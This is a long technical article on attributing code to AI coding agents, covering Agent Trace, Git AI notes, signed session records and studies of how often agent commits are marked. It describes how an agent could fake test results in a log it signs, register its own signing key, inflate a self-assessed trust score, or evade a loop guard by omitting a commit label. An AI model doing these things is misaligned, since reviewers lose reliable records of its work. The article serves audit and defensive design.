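Cursor excludes four things from the format: legal ownership of the code, the training data that influenced it, its quality, and how tools should display the records. A team can use the records to find which model wrote a function, but not to decide whether the function is good or whether the company owns it.

Cursor also doesn't specify where to keep the records, suggesting local files, Git notes, a database "or anything else". A record can't go inside the commit it describes, because adding it would change the commit's hash, so each tool has to choose another place. Two tools that follow the format might therefore be unable to find each other's records.

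The draft does not define how to handle rebases and merges, which is a large gap for Git users because a rebase leaves the records attached to the old commits. Cursor expects open-source projects to try different methods and may revise the draft in response. Jujutsu, a newer version control system, gives each change an identifier that stays the same through a rebase. A tool could use that identifier to find the record after a rebase, but the line numbers could be wrong if the rebase put the change on top of a colleague's additions.

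The content hash is meant to let tools find code that someone has moved, such as a function now in another file, by searching the project for text with the same hash. Cursor's examples use MurmurHash3, a fast hash designed for lookup tables, and only eight characters of output. A forger could quite quickly find different text with the same hash, so a matching hash is poor evidence that nobody has altered the code.

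### How Git AI captures edits

Git AI installs hooks in each coding agent it supports. These are commands that run automatically before and after the agent uses a tool. As Git AI explained when it released version 1.0, the hook before an edit saves a checkpoint and attributes any changes since the previous checkpoint to a person. The hook after the edit saves another checkpoint and attributes the new changes to the agent. Current versions also cover shell commands, so if an agent runs a program that generates a file, Git AI attributes the file's lines to the agent.

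Unlike Claude Code's co-author line, this method also works when Ana runs `git commit` herself, because Git AI already has the agent's edits in its checkpoints.

When Ana commits, Git AI combines the checkpoints into a list and attaches it to the commit as a Git note. A note is a piece of text that Git stores separately and links to a commit's hash, so adding one leaves the commit unchanged. According to Git AI's guide to its method, the note for Ana's commit would begin like this:

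```
invoice.py
  session_1 11-20
```

Below the list, the note records each session's agent, model and human author, along with a `messages_url` that links to the conversation. A later version also links each line to the tool call that produced it, which should save a lot of reading when a session lasted for hours. Git AI's *AI Blame* describes a command that works like `git blame` but prints "Claude Code" or "Cursor" beside the lines those agents wrote.

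Notes keep product names out of commit messages, which addresses the kernel developers' complaint about advertising. But an ordinary clone doesn't download them. Git AI uploads and downloads its notes when its users push and fetch, while anyone without the extension has to fetch them by hand.

According to Git AI's *Changelog*, developers' uploads of notes can collide in repositories with about 1,000 commits an hour, and some notes never arrive. Git AI now offers to store notes on a separate server, which avoids the collisions but means the notes are no longer in the repository.

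### Following lines through rewritten history

A rebase or squash would normally leave a note behind with the old commit. Git AI detects these operations and writes new notes, typically within a tenth of a second. Git AI described the methods in version 1.0:

- After a rebase, it takes the attributions from the tip of the old branch and goes through the new commits in order, matching the lines that each one adds. It can match lines even if the developer reordered or slightly changed them while resolving a conflict.
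- When a developer squashes several commits, it works out which of the agents' lines are left and lists them in one note.
- After a cherry-pick, which copies a single commit to another branch, it uses `git blame` to find the AI-written lines and lists them in the copy's note.

Git AI's developers have since rewritten this part from scratch because some teams were losing attributions under heavy load. They now test it with random sequences of rebases, squashes and similar operations.

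Git AI lists `git mv`, the ordinary command for renaming a file, as unsupported, along with tools that rewrite a project's whole history. Squashing or rebasing on GitHub's website needs extra setup because GitHub creates the new commit on its own servers, where the extension isn't running. The project then has to use Git AI's team version or add Git AI's open-source script to the automated jobs that run on each change.

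### Ten lines, three changes and a squash

In this invented example, the agent writes the rounding function, and Ana changes three of its lines and then squashes both commits on her own machine. Meanwhile, a colleague adds five lines near the top of the file on the main branch.

| Step | Where the ten lines are | Lines that Git AI lists for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| The agent writes ten lines and Ana commits them | 11–20 | 11–20 |
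| Ana changes lines 14 to 16 and commits again | 11–20 | None in the second commit |
| Ana squashes both commits onto the main branch | 16–25 | 16–18 and 22–25 |

On the main branch, `git blame` shows Ana as the author of all ten lines. Git AI attributes seven to the agent's session and lines 19 to 21 to Ana. If she had used GitHub's squash button without the extra setup, the new commit would have no note and all ten lines would appear to be hers.

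The Agent Trace record contains the hash of Ana's first commit, but `git blame` now returns the squashed commit, which has no record. Searching for the content hash would also fail, because it covers all ten lines and three of them have changed. Hashing smaller ranges would have helped only if no range contained both lines that Ana later changed and lines that she left alone. To keep the attribution, some tool has to write a new record when the commits are squashed. Git AI does this for its own notes, while Cursor leaves it to others.

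The two designs can also classify the three changed lines differently. Suppose that Ana only renamed a variable in them. Git AI attributes the lines to her because she changed them last, though it can separately record that she overrode the agent's version. In Agent Trace they would be `mixed`, a type that Cursor defines to include AI output edited by a human. The function would therefore count as 70% AI-written in Git AI, but as 70% AI-written and 30% mixed in Agent Trace. Git AI has also used a third category at times. A sample commit summary in Git AI's *git-ai* lists 92% for the AI, 6% for the user and 2% "mixed".

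The same rule can overstate the agent's share. If Ana writes ten lines and asks the agent to rename a variable in all of them, the agent is the last to change every line. Git AI ignores changes by automatic formatters when it assigns credit, but it treats a rename by an agent as an ordinary edit.

### Edits that go unreported

Git AI relies on the agent's own software to report each edit, and that software changes often. The *Changelog* describes three changes that caused Git AI to silently miss the agent's edits until its developers released a fix. GitHub renamed the tools in its Copilot command-line app, OpenAI changed the format of the tool names in its Codex desktop app, and Cursor added a new editing tool.

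These mistakes probably inflate the human share. If Git AI doesn't recognise an agent's edit, it attributes the change to a person at the checkpoint before the next edit it does recognise, as it does with any unexplained change. Code that Ana copies from a chatbot in her browser is probably also attributed to her, because no agent reported writing it. An AI label is therefore better evidence of who wrote a line than a human label.

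Git AI can also wrongly attribute human work to an agent. The *Changelog* lists a fix for leftover entries from old prompts that appeared in the notes of entirely human commits. If Ana types in a file while the agent is running a long shell command, her changes would also fall between the two checkpoints, and Git AI might attribute them to the agent.

Git AI's developers emphasise that they never guess which code is AI-written, but they make an exception for agents that commit under their own names. If such a commit has no note, Git AI compares the author's email address or GitHub username with a list of known agents. If Copilot's address is on the list, Git AI would attribute the forged Copilot commit from safnet's experiment to Copilot.

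There is little evidence of how often any of this goes wrong. Git AI's *Track AI Code all the way to production* answers "How accurate is Git AI?" by describing the method, but gives no error rate. Git AI's documentation and changelog cite no independent test either. For a convincing test, researchers would need files in which they already knew who had typed each line. They could then put those files through the usual edits, rebases and squashes, and compare Git AI's attributions with the known ones. Git AI's random tests of history rewrites are useful, but they can't catch an edit that an agent failed to report.

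### Who can change or omit a record

Neither design includes a signature. An Agent Trace record has no field for one, though a toolmaker could add it under `metadata`, which accepts any extra information. Other tools would have no standard way to check it.

Git AI stores its notes outside the commit, so a signature on the commit doesn't cover them. Ana could use Git's own `git notes` command to change `session_1 11-20` to `session_1 11-12`, and her commit would keep its "Verified" badge. An agent with command-line access could do the same. Git keeps earlier versions of the notes, which might reveal the edit, but someone with enough access to the repository could overwrite that history too. Code for reading these notes, published on docs.rs, calls the list of lines an "attestation section". In security, an attestation usually means a signed statement, but these lists are unsigned. Other tools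 do sign records of this kind.

Leaving the record out is easier than faking it. Ana can turn off the extension or work on a computer that doesn't have it. A company can reduce this risk by installing Git AI on every work computer through its device management software. Git AI also writes notes for some commits that contain no AI code. These tell a reviewer more than a missing note would, because they show that the extension was running and recorded no agent edits.

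### Opening the conversation later

Git AI stores conversations outside Git, and who can read them depends on how a team has set it up. When someone uses it alone, it keeps the transcripts in a database on that person's computer. A colleague can see from the note that an agent wrote line 16, but can't open the conversation. If Ana replaces her laptop without copying the database, she loses access to the conversation too.

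Git AI removes passwords and personal information from transcripts, which teams can then store on Git AI's servers or their own. According to the project's description, engineers and agents can read transcripts and summaries for any block of AI-written code. But a later update limited access to raw transcripts to the people who created them, so that companies could open their usage dashboards to all staff without exposing private sessions. Under that rule, a maintainer investigating a fault after Ana has left the company might have a working link to the transcript but no permission to read it.

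Agent Trace has the same weakness. In Cursor's examples, the conversation is stored on Cursor's servers, and the draft sets no rules for how long a company keeps it or who may read it.

Neither design binds the code to the conversation's contents, and neither does Copilot's link to its session log. Agent Trace's hash covers only the code, and no transcript hash appears in Git AI's published description of its notes.

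### Backing and ownership in late 2026

Git AI began as the weekend project of a developer who wanted to know how much of his code was AI-generated. He found that the line counts in Cursor's and Claude Code's dashboards never came close to matching GitHub's. Version 1.0 supported three products. By late November 2026, Git AI listed twelve agents that run on a developer's machine and four that run in the cloud.

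In June, Git AI's *Track AI code from prompt to production* listed 54 contributors and about 2,100 GitHub stars. By early November it had 2,900 stars. Git AI claims that hundreds of engineering teams use it, many of them at Fortune 100 companies, but doesn't name any of them in its documentation.

In September OpenAI hired Git AI's founders to work on Codex. Four Signals' *Same mission, bigger stage* (2026), which summarises a report by the technology site The New Stack, says the founders will build tools that show companies what they get for their spending on agents. Git AI's website now describes it as "part of OpenAI". It isn't clear whether OpenAI bought the company or only hired its founders, since in early November the site's copyright notice still named a separate firm, Next Element, Inc. The extension is still open source and still supports Codex's competitors.

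OpenAI's involvement creates a conflict of interest. Companies use Git AI to compare agents, for instance by how much of each one's code survives review, and OpenAI sells one of those agents. If the developers were slow to fix the tracking of a rival's edits, that rival would appear to have written less code. Few customers would know why, even though anyone can inspect the extension's code and recount the lines from the notes. There is no sign that such a delay has happened.

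Agent Trace has been less active. Its repository had two commits at the end of January, and its version number had not changed by late November. The format's published rules accept only two-part version numbers such as 0.1, so they would reject Cursor's own examples, which use 0.1.0. The mistake is trivial, but it was still there after ten months, which may mean that few toolmakers were checking their records against the draft.

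Both owners are also expanding into storing and reviewing code. NDTV Profit's *Taking On Microsoft's GitHub?* reports that Cursor, now owned by SpaceX, launched Origin, an alternative to GitHub, in August. On 4 November OpenAI announced it would acquire Pierre, whose software already displays files and changes in the Codex app. When Git AI released version 1.0, it asked staff at GitHub and other hosting companies to help it show reviewers which lines in a diff were AI-generated. OpenAI and Cursor could now build that display into their own products.

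## Signed records of the session behind a commit

A reviewer can use Agent Trace, Git AI or Copilot's log links to get from code to a conversation, but none of them would reveal whether someone had edited the conversation afterwards. To make such edits detectable, someone has to sign the session's contents and tie them to the files it produced. A proposal at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, covers the session. SLSA, a security standard for software suppliers, covers how a change enters a repository. A small tool called agentdiff signs a short record for each commit.

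### A common format for session logs

Each agent product has its own log format, so a program that checks logs has to handle every product separately. Birkholz, Heldt and Steele (2026), in *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records*, propose one format for all of them, with a signature around it. A session in this format is a list of entries of five kinds:

| Entry | What it holds | Example from Ana's rounding fix |
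|---|---|---|
| Message | A prompt from the user or a reply from the model | Ana's request |
| Tool call | The tool's name and input | The command that starts the tests |
| Tool result | The output, and whether the tool failed | "212 passed" |
| Reasoning | The model's thinking, if the agent exposes it | A note on why to round after adding up |
| Event | A change in the session itself | Ana allows the agent to run shell commands |

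A tool result can carry the identifier of its call, so a reader can match a result such as "212 passed" to the command that produced it. Reasoning entries may be unreadable because some companies encrypt their models' reasoning before it reaches the log.

Every record must name the model and its provider. It may also include the agent's version and working folder, the state of the repository, and a list of files and line ranges. This list is much like Agent Trace's and has the same four types of contributor. Birkholz and colleagues say they have not yet tested it against real sessions.

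*Verifiable Agent Conversations* (Birkholz and Heldt, 2026, earlier working copy) based its format on logs of 1,452 sessions from Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Codex CLI, OpenCode and Cursor, all spent fixing security flaws. Cursor's logs had no timestamps, session identifiers or model names, so the conversion software had to make up an identifier and enter "unknown" for the model. Signing such a record protects that entry from later changes but can't recover the missing name.

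### What the signature covers

The signature uses COSE, an IETF standard for signing compact data. The signed envelope has a protected header, an unprotected header, a payload and the signature. The payload is the record, including the whole session. The signature covers the payload and the protected header, so it no longer matches if someone changes even one character of the log.

The unprotected header holds the session's identifier, the agent's vendor, the start time and a hash of the payload. Programs can use this summary to sort records without opening them. Because the signature doesn't cover this header, someone could change the vendor from "anthropic" to "google" without invalidating the signature. A careful program would use the summary to find a record, then take the facts from the payload.

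Toolmakers can also store the payload separately from the envelope, which suits Git because long logs would bloat a repository. The reader then needs both to verify the signature, and can't do so once the log is deleted, which happens after 30 days with Claude Code's default settings. Birkholz and colleagues recommend keeping records for at least 12 months.

For a reviewer, the format's main weakness is that records don't have to be linked to a commit. The field for the repository's state describes the commit "at the time of a conversation", which could mean the one the agent started from or the one it produced. A signed record can therefore show that a log is unaltered without linking it to a particular change. A toolmaker could add a hash of the resulting files, since the format accepts extra fields.

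According to the draft's security section, a valid signature doesn't guarantee that the contents are true, and nobody can detect changes made before signing. Birkholz and colleagues promised more in slides for an IETF meeting: "Cryptographic proof that recorded = actual behavior".

### Where the proposal stands

The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document that expires after six months unless its authors replace it. Birkholz and colleagues submitted the first version in February 2026. The second version is dated 31 August, two days after the first expired.

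They are still looking for an IETF group to take it on. At the Shenzhen meeting on 16 March (IETF, 2026), they hoped for a new working group or, failing that, adoption by the group behind vCon, a container format for recorded conversations such as phone calls. The vCon group heard a presentation in July. According to the minutes (IETF, 2026), Jonathan Rosenberg strongly supported the work and suggested adding it to the charter once the group finished its current tasks. The minutes record no decision to adopt it.

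Other proposals have begun to build on this draft. In July, the IETF's *References to draft-birkholz-verifiable-agent-conversations* listed three that cited it. One puts the agent's trace inside a vCon container and uses the container's own signing method.

### What SLSA and agentdiff sign

Version 1.2 of SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) added a source track, a set of requirements for how an organisation should look after its code. SLSA's *Source* requires version control at level 1. Level 2 adds a reliable history and "source provenance", a set of attestations about each revision. At level 3, according to SLSA's summary of the new version, the organisation must also enforce its technical controls continuously.

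The track is meant to let others verify that a revision was made through the expected process. For Ana's fix, the attestation could help a customer confirm that the change reached the main branch in the way her company requires. It would not show what she asked the agent to do or whether the tests passed. The company's claims about a branch also don't cover revisions made before it enrolled that branch.

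The open-source tool agentdiff creates a record for each commit. Hooks in Claude Code, Cursor, Codex and other agents log each edit. When a developer commits, agentdiff combines these logs into a record in Agent Trace's format, which includes the agent, the model, the line ranges and a session identifier. If the developer has set up a key, agentdiff signs the record. Teammates can find the public key in the repository and check the signature with one command.

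In version 0.1.30, the record includes only about the first 100 characters of the prompt, and the tool's description mentions no hash of the full session log. Checking the signature would reveal whether someone had changed the model's name in the record, but not whether they had rewritten the conversation.

### Tying a log to a commit

A toolmaker could bind Ana's commit to the full log in four steps:

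1. When the agent finishes, save the session log and compute its hash: h_log = SHA-256(log).
2. Have Git compute the tree hash of the project's files, h_tree.
3. Write a short statement that holds both hashes, the starting commit, the prompt, and the versions of the model and tools.
4. Sign the statement with a private key, and store the statement and signature where readers of the commit can find them.

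With invented values, shortened here, the statement might look like this:

```
log     sha256:9c41...
tree    7b1f0c9e...
parent  c04e91d7...
prompt  Fix rounding error in invoice totals
model   example-model-4
tools   example-agent 2.1, Python 3.13, pytest 8.4
```

The statement uses the tree hash because that hash exists before the commit does, so the commit message can include a hash of the statement. If the statement contained the commit's own hash instead, each hash would depend on the other. Most repositories still compute tree hashes with SHA-1, and researchers have produced different files with the same SHA-1 hash, so a cautious toolmaker would also include a SHA-256 hash of the files.

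A reader needs the statement, the log and the commit, and makes three checks:

- **Signature:** a key that the reader trusts signed exactly this statement.
- **Log:** the SHA-256 hash of the log equals h_log.
- **Tree:** the commit's tree line equals h_tree.

Suppose that the log of Ana's session ends with "211 passed, 1 failed", and that somebody would like to hide the failure.

| What someone does afterwards | Signature | Log | Tree |
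|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Edits the log to read "212 passed" | Pass | **Fail** | Pass |
| Edits the log and puts its new hash in the statement | **Fail** | Pass | Pass |
| Supplies the log of another session | Pass | **Fail** | Pass |
| Supplies another session's log with that session's signed statement | Pass | Pass | **Fail** |
| Amends the commit and changes a file | Pass | Pass | **Fail** |
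| Amends only the commit message | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Without the log hash, someone could attach any log to the signed statement. The tree hash is also needed, because someone could otherwise present a genuine log and statement as the record of any commit, including one from a different project.

The tree check can't distinguish between two sessions that ended with the same files. If Ana later asks an agent to review the project and the agent changes nothing, the review ends with the same tree as the session that wrote the fix. The starting commit distinguishes them, because the review began from the commit containing the fix and the original session began from the commit before it.

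The last row matters because the agent claims in the message that "All tests pass". Somebody could add that sentence after the session, and all three checks would still succeed. If Ana's tool puts the statement's hash in the message and signs the commit, amending the message also discards the commit's signature.

### Checks that fail for honest reasons

Ordinary work can also break a binding. If Ana squashes her commits and the main branch hasn't changed, the new commit has the same tree as her last one and the check succeeds. If a colleague has merged something, the squashed commit includes that work too, so its tree hash is different and the check fails. GitHub could sign a second statement that it made the squashed commit from Ana's reviewed one. This would fit well with SLSA's source provenance, which already covers how revisions enter a branch.

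Birkholz and colleagues require tools to sign a session record only when the conversation has ended or at defined checkpoints. If an agent makes two commits in a session, its tool could treat each commit as a checkpoint and hash the log up to that point. Each signed statement should then include the hash of the previous one, so that removing a checkpoint from the middle would break the chain.

Prompts and tool outputs can contain passwords or customers' names, but removing these after signing makes the log check fail. The draft calls for configurable redaction, which a tool can apply before it signs. IETF slides from the July vCon session go further and say that users can remove one entry containing personal information and keep the rest of the trace. One way to do this is to hash every entry separately and sign the list of hashes, so that a reader can still check the remaining entries. The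 tool should add random data to each entry before hashing it, or someone could recover a short entry, such as a name, by hashing likely guesses.

### False and misleading records that pass

None of the three checks would catch a false log if the agent writes the log and controls the key. The agent could record "212 passed" without running the tests, hash that log and sign the statement. Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge in their draft that an agent that controls its own recording can omit or falsify entries.

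A log can also be incomplete by accident. Git AI missed edits when GitHub and OpenAI renamed their agents' tools. A signed log that relied on the same hooks would have had the same gaps, and the signature would have preserved them. At the July meeting, Ben Curtis asked whether the records should include the list of available tools and the system prompt, the product's standing instructions to the model. The August version has no separate field for either, so a reader might see that an agent never ran the security scanner without being able to tell whether it had one.

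Checking that a signed log is accurate does not catch poor work. In the session where Copilot ran 212 tests and then edited another file, the log would show that order, but the reviewer would still have to notice that the tests came before the edit. An accurate log also preserves any malicious instructions that the agent came across, and Birkholz and colleagues warn that these may take effect if someone gives the record to another AI system. A team that asks a chatbot to summarise signed logs takes this risk.

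A person can edit files between the agent's last action and the signature. Suppose Ana changes a tax rate by hand after the agent stops, and a hook signs the statement when she commits. The tree hash includes her change but the log doesn't, and all three checks succeed. If the tool had signed as soon as the agent stopped, the tree check would have failed and alerted the reviewer. Edits in later commits can also mislead readers, because the old statement remains valid for the old commit but doesn't cover the file's current contents.

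Somebody could also stage a more presentable session. After a messy session with an agent, Ana could return to the starting commit, give a new agent the finished code and ask it to add the code and run the tests. The new log would be genuine, and it would start from the right parent commit and end at the right tree. A binding shows that a session ended with these files, but not whether an earlier session had already produced them.

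### Who writes the log and who holds the key

The model in a coding agent writes a request to run a command, and the program around it, such as Claude Code, runs the command and returns the output. That program can copy the real output into the log, so the log doesn't have to depend on the model's later description of it. A platform such as GitHub can run the program on its own servers and keep both the log and the signing key there.

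| Who writes the log and signs it | What a valid signature helps to rule out | What could still be false |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's model | Changes by other people after signing | Anything the model wrote |
| The program around the model | Test results that the model invented | Anything changed by someone who controls the computer |
| The platform | Changes by the developer | Anything changed or lost by the platform |

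The second row is true only if the model can't access the log or the key. On a laptop, an agent that can run shell commands usually has the same permissions as its user. Only Ana's account can open the file containing agentdiff's private key, which keeps out other people who use the computer but not an agent running under her account. The public keys are stored in a part of the repository that branch protection doesn't cover, so an agent that can push there could probably register its own key.

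An agent can also give agentdiff its own account of the task, a list of the files it read and a "trust" score, which agentdiff attaches to the next record. If the agent rates its work at 92, the signature protects that score from later changes, but the score is still the agent's assessment of its own work.

Birkholz and colleagues suggest isolating the signing key from other software on the developer's machine or keeping it in a hardware security module, as Cursor does. But if the agent can send the module any file to sign, it can get a valid signature on a false log even though the key never leaves the device. The program that writes the log therefore needs protection too.

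The value of a signature also depends on where the log was before it was signed. If GitHub signed the sessions that Copilot's command-line tool uploads from laptops, its signature would show only what GitHub received. In a cloud session, the developer never handles the log. The platform is therefore the best signer for guarding against a dishonest developer or a misbehaving agent, but the worst for settling a dispute with the platform itself.

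An outside party can reduce that dependence. Emirdag (2026), in *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT*, proposes that the company operating an agent sign the record of its actions, with an independent party also taking part. SCITT is an IETF design in which a separate service enters signed statements in a log that nobody can rewrite, and returns a receipt showing that the statement existed by a certain time. Without a receipt, a signer could backdate a record, or disown it by claiming that a thief had used the key. In Ana's case, a receipt could also show that the tidy second session took place hours after the commit, but not that the program had left a failed test out of the record before signing it.

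### Repeating the edits and re-running the agent

A reader who has the starting commit and the log can also use software to apply each logged edit in order and compute the tree hash of the result. This involves no model, so it should give the same answer every time. If Ana changed a tax rate by hand before the signature, the result would differ from the committed tree's hash.

The check is harder when the agent changes files with shell commands, because the reader's software has to run those commands again. A different version of a code formatter might move one space and change the hash, which is a good reason to include tool versions in the statement. Birkholz and Heldt found that logs from Claude Code and Gemini CLI don't include line numbers for edits, so the software also has to search the original file for the replaced text.

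Running the agent again from the same prompt will often produce a different tree. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, and usually picks each one by a weighted random draw. Suppose a session has 5,000 tokens and a second run has a 99.9% chance of making the same choice at each. If the choices are independent, the chance of an identical session is 0.999^5000, or about 0.7%. Different words can still produce the same code, but one different choice early on can lead the agent to another file.

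Turning off the random draw makes a model's output more repeatable but may not make it identical every time. Servers process many requests together, which can cause small rounding differences that change which token the model picks when two are nearly tied. The draft has fields for the model's name and provider but none for sampling settings, although a tool could add them. A separate vCon proposal from the July meeting records temperature, which controls how random the draw is, but it covers summaries, transcripts and translations rather than coding sessions.

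Conditions outside the model also change. A package server may offer a newer library, a web page may have moved, and the provider may have retired the model. A tester can supply the saved tool results instead of contacting those services again, but only while the new run makes the same requests as the old one. If the agent asks for a file it didn't open the first time, the log won't contain the result.

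A different result is therefore poor evidence that somebody forged the log, and a matching result would not prove it genuine, since a forger could have written a plausible history for code that any capable agent would produce. For Ana's rounding fix, rerunning the tests on the signed tree with the tool versions in the statement is usually more useful. If they fail, the reviewer can compare the new output with the recorded output to see whether the failure was already there when the agent finished.

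## How much agent work carries a mark

Readers need a mark showing that an agent was involved before they can open a session log or check a signed record. It is hard to say how often agent work carries one, because researchers usually find agent commits by searching for marks and so miss the commits that have none. To measure the marked share, they need a project where they already know what the agents wrote.

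### A project written entirely by agents

In *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\*=RE*, Lu, Deng and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to translate a long mathematical proof into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The proof is part of the argument for a major theorem about quantum entanglement and computation. They report that language-model sessions generated all 126,367 lines of the finished library and made every commit, while people set goals and checked the definitions.

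The team then audited the 2,778 commits made up to 24 June 2026, looking for agents' names on author lines and in co-author trailers:

| What the commit showed | Commits | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An agent's account on the author line | 464 | 16.7% |
| A person's account, with an agent in a trailer | 324 | 11.7% |
| A person's account and no agent | 1,990 | 71.6% |

In a project where people wrote none of the code, only 28.4% of the commits named an agent, and 83.3% had a person on the author line.

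In the early months, agent sessions ran in terminals on the developers' own machines and committed with the Git name and address already set up there, as the agent on Ana's laptop does. They also added no trailers, though nobody meant to hide the agents. The team gave its agents separate accounts and trailers only later, and the earlier commits stayed unmarked. Tietze (2026), in *Identify Codex CLI Git Commits for an Audit Trail*, uses a few lines of settings to put "Codex" on the author line of commits made by OpenAI's command-line agent. Someone has to think of adding such settings before the agent starts committing.

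The team itself reports that agents made every commit. Its surviving usage records cover about 30 billion tokens, so the agents did a great deal of work, but Lu and colleagues do not report matching each commit to a session. If a person made a few of the 1,990 unmarked commits, the marked share of the agents' work would be slightly higher than 28.4%.

The same thing happened in code review. Bot accounts opened all 6,426 threads of comments on particular lines of code. Of the 790 replies in those threads, 782 appeared under ordinary user accounts, and Lu and colleagues say agents posted them using developers' logins. A researcher studying how people respond to automated review would have mistaken these replies for human answers.

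The project also used one of its marks to guard against automatic repair jobs getting stuck in a loop. The jobs put a label such as `[claude-review-fix]` in the subject line of each commit, and a script stopped them after five labelled commits in a row. An unlabelled commit reset the count, so a repair agent that left out the label could have kept going.

The 28.4% applies to one project and mostly reflects when its team changed the settings. For other teams, the share could be anywhere from none to all. *Who Approved This?* (2026), a case study of a financial technology startup, handles this uncertainty by sorting pull requests into three groups. The first group has an explicit agent mark. The second has no mark but came from the team lead's account. Agents opened nearly all of the lead's pull requests, so the study infers that an agent was involved. Unmarked pull requests from the other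 engineers are labelled "unmarked" rather than counted as human work, because those engineers used agents too.

### Counting marks across 180 million repositories

For public code as a whole, the broadest count comes from Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*. They searched World of Code, a research archive of more than 180 million repositories, using snapshots from December 2024, October 2025 and April 2026. They looked for four kinds of trace and checked 495 matches by hand:

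| Trace | Example | Correct in October 2025 sample | Correct in April 2026 sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent's account on the author line | OpenHands | 100% | 100% |
| Text in the commit message | "Generated with Claude Code" | 75.0% | 90.5% |
| A suffix on a person's author name | "(aider)" | 78.9% | 86.8% |
| A configuration file in the project | `CLAUDE.md` | Not checked | 92.0% |

A configuration file shows only that someone has set a project up for an agent, and doesn't mark any particular commit. In April 2026, 21,078 projects had a configuration file for Claude, and 63.6% of them also had at least one commit with Claude's name on it. In the rest, people may never have used Claude or may have used it without leaving a mark on any commit.

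Khosravani and Mockus searched the October 2025 snapshot for Anthropic's address on the author line and found 28,154 Claude Code commits. When they also searched commit messages, the total rose to 850,157. The first search had found only 3.3% of these because Claude Code's name is normally in a trailer in the commit message.

All 850,157 commits had a mark, because the search could find only marked commits. The 3.3% therefore doesn't measure how much of Claude Code's work has a mark, but it is a reason for caution about studies that look only for bot accounts.

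Some of those matches will be wrong. A quarter of the message matches in the October 2025 sample were wrong, although that sample covered several agents and doesn't give a rate for Claude Code. Even if a quarter of the extra Claude Code commits were false matches, the author-line search would have found only about 4% of the remaining commits. Text matching can also be far more accurate. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) used author names and co-author trailers to find 48,563 agent commits, and its hand check of 500 found no errors.

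Khosravani and Mockus treat their total as a lower bound because it leaves out commits whose marks they did not search for and commits that never had one. Both gaps could be large. Their first search for Replit, a service that builds apps from prompts, matched four commits in the October 2025 snapshot. After they added a trailer they had overlooked, the search matched 312,705. On unmarked commits, *Agentic Much?* (2026), which draws on a list of traces from more than 50 agents, points out that users can turn off all of these traces, as they can with Claude Code's trailer.

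The total is a lower bound only if Khosravani and Mockus missed more Claude Code commits than they wrongly included. That seems very likely, because in Lu and colleagues' repository, a search for agents' accounts and trailers would have missed 1,990 of 2,778 commits.

Marked commits are becoming more common. Khosravani and Mockus examined projects with at least one marked agent commit and found that the marked share of commits, excluding ordinary bots, rose from 1.6% in December 2025 to 6.7% in March 2026. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent or Human?*, studied 1,226 established open-source projects and found a rise for Claude Code alone from 0.3% of the commits they tested in mid-2025 to 10.8% in August 2026. Neither study can show how much of the rise comes from greater use of agents and how much from more frequent labelling. If Lu and colleagues' repository had been in either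 sample, its agents' share would have appeared to jump when the team changed its settings, even though agents had been writing everything all along.

### Agent's work or a person's commit with a trailer

A commit with Claude in a trailer may be entirely the agent's work, or it may be a person's work with some help. Khosravani and Mockus tried to distinguish the two when they checked commit-message matches by hand. They accepted 146 matches as genuine and judged that an agent had written or automatically formatted 139 of them in full. The other 7 (4.8%) were human commits with an agent's trailer.

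That suggests human work makes up a small part of the total, but the evidence is thin. Khosravani and Mockus worked from the commit message and the project's address, without seeing the session. The message can look the same whether Claude Code wrote a fix or only committed it, so some of the 139 could be human work. The 4.8% also comes from a sample covering several agents, and they did not measure the rate among the 850,157 Claude Code commits. They recommend calling such commits "agent-touched", which is about as much as a trailer can show.

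Labels on pull requests have a similar problem. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) examined the commits in 3,940 merged pull requests from four agents, excluding Codex. On average, 78.8% of the commits in each pull request had an agent's login or mark, and in 54.1% of the pull requests every commit did. Attributing all the code in these pull requests to agents would therefore probably count a fair amount of human work as theirs, although some of the unmarked commits may also have come from agents.

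### 814,522 pull requests and 843 commits

Codex leaves a very different record from Claude Code. Khosravani and Mockus compared their commit counts with AIDev, a public dataset of agents' pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025:

| Agent | Pull requests in AIDev | Commits found, October 2025 snapshot |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 814,522 | 843 |
| GitHub Copilot | 50,447 | 1,127,201 |
| Cursor | 32,941 | 0 |
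| Devin | 29,744 | 215,998 |
| Claude Code | 5,137 | 850,157 |

Codex had 966 pull requests for every marked commit. Claude Code's work, by contrast, shows up more in commits than in pull requests. Khosravani and Mockus found its commits in 7,102 repositories over the period AIDev covers, and 79% of those repositories are missing from AIDev's pull requests.

They attribute the gap for Codex and Cursor to squash merging. *The Ground Is Shifting* (2026) explains that squashing can reduce a month of work to one commit, so researchers who study the main branch can't see the steps or how many there were. The agents' trailers disappear too, unless the new commit's message repeats them.

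Squash merging must account for some of the missing Codex marks, but probably not most, because many Codex commits probably never had a mark. In a forum post, *Does OpenAI Codex add any default commit-level metadata in Git workflows?*, a user studying AI-assisted commits reports finding nothing in Codex's commits that identified it. The blogger Vaughan (2026) dates Codex's co-author trailer to a change on 17 February 2026, months after the snapshot. Vaughan says the trailer is on by default, but according to OpenAI's *Sample Configuration*, it takes effect only when the user has enabled a separate feature.

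The search was also narrow. Khosravani and Mockus counted a Codex commit only if its message contained "Generated by Codex" or "codex-cli", because a broader search for "codex" matched ordinary projects with that word in their names. The newer trailer, `Codex <noreply@openai.com>`, contains neither phrase, which may be why the April 2026 snapshot yielded only 731 Codex commits. The search may have missed Cursor commits for a similar reason. It found none, while Horikawa and colleagues found 1,160 in a much smaller set of projects by searching for the author account `cursoragent`.

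Copilot's commits show that marks can survive squashing. Copilot usually begins a pull request with a commit called "Initial plan", and when someone squashes the pull request, that title can end up in the new commit's message. Horikawa and colleagues identified Copilot's commits on main branches by its account on the author line, and found the phrase in 26.3% of those from February 2026. In these commits, Copilot's name had survived the squash too. Khosravani and Mockus found no such account for Codex, and without one, only the message of a squashed commit could identify the agent.

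A researcher could measure the loss directly by counting the marks on each pull request's original commits and again on the commits that reached the main branch. Khosravani and Mockus do not report this comparison, so while the 843 shows how little of Codex's work their search could find, it doesn't measure how many marks squashing removed.

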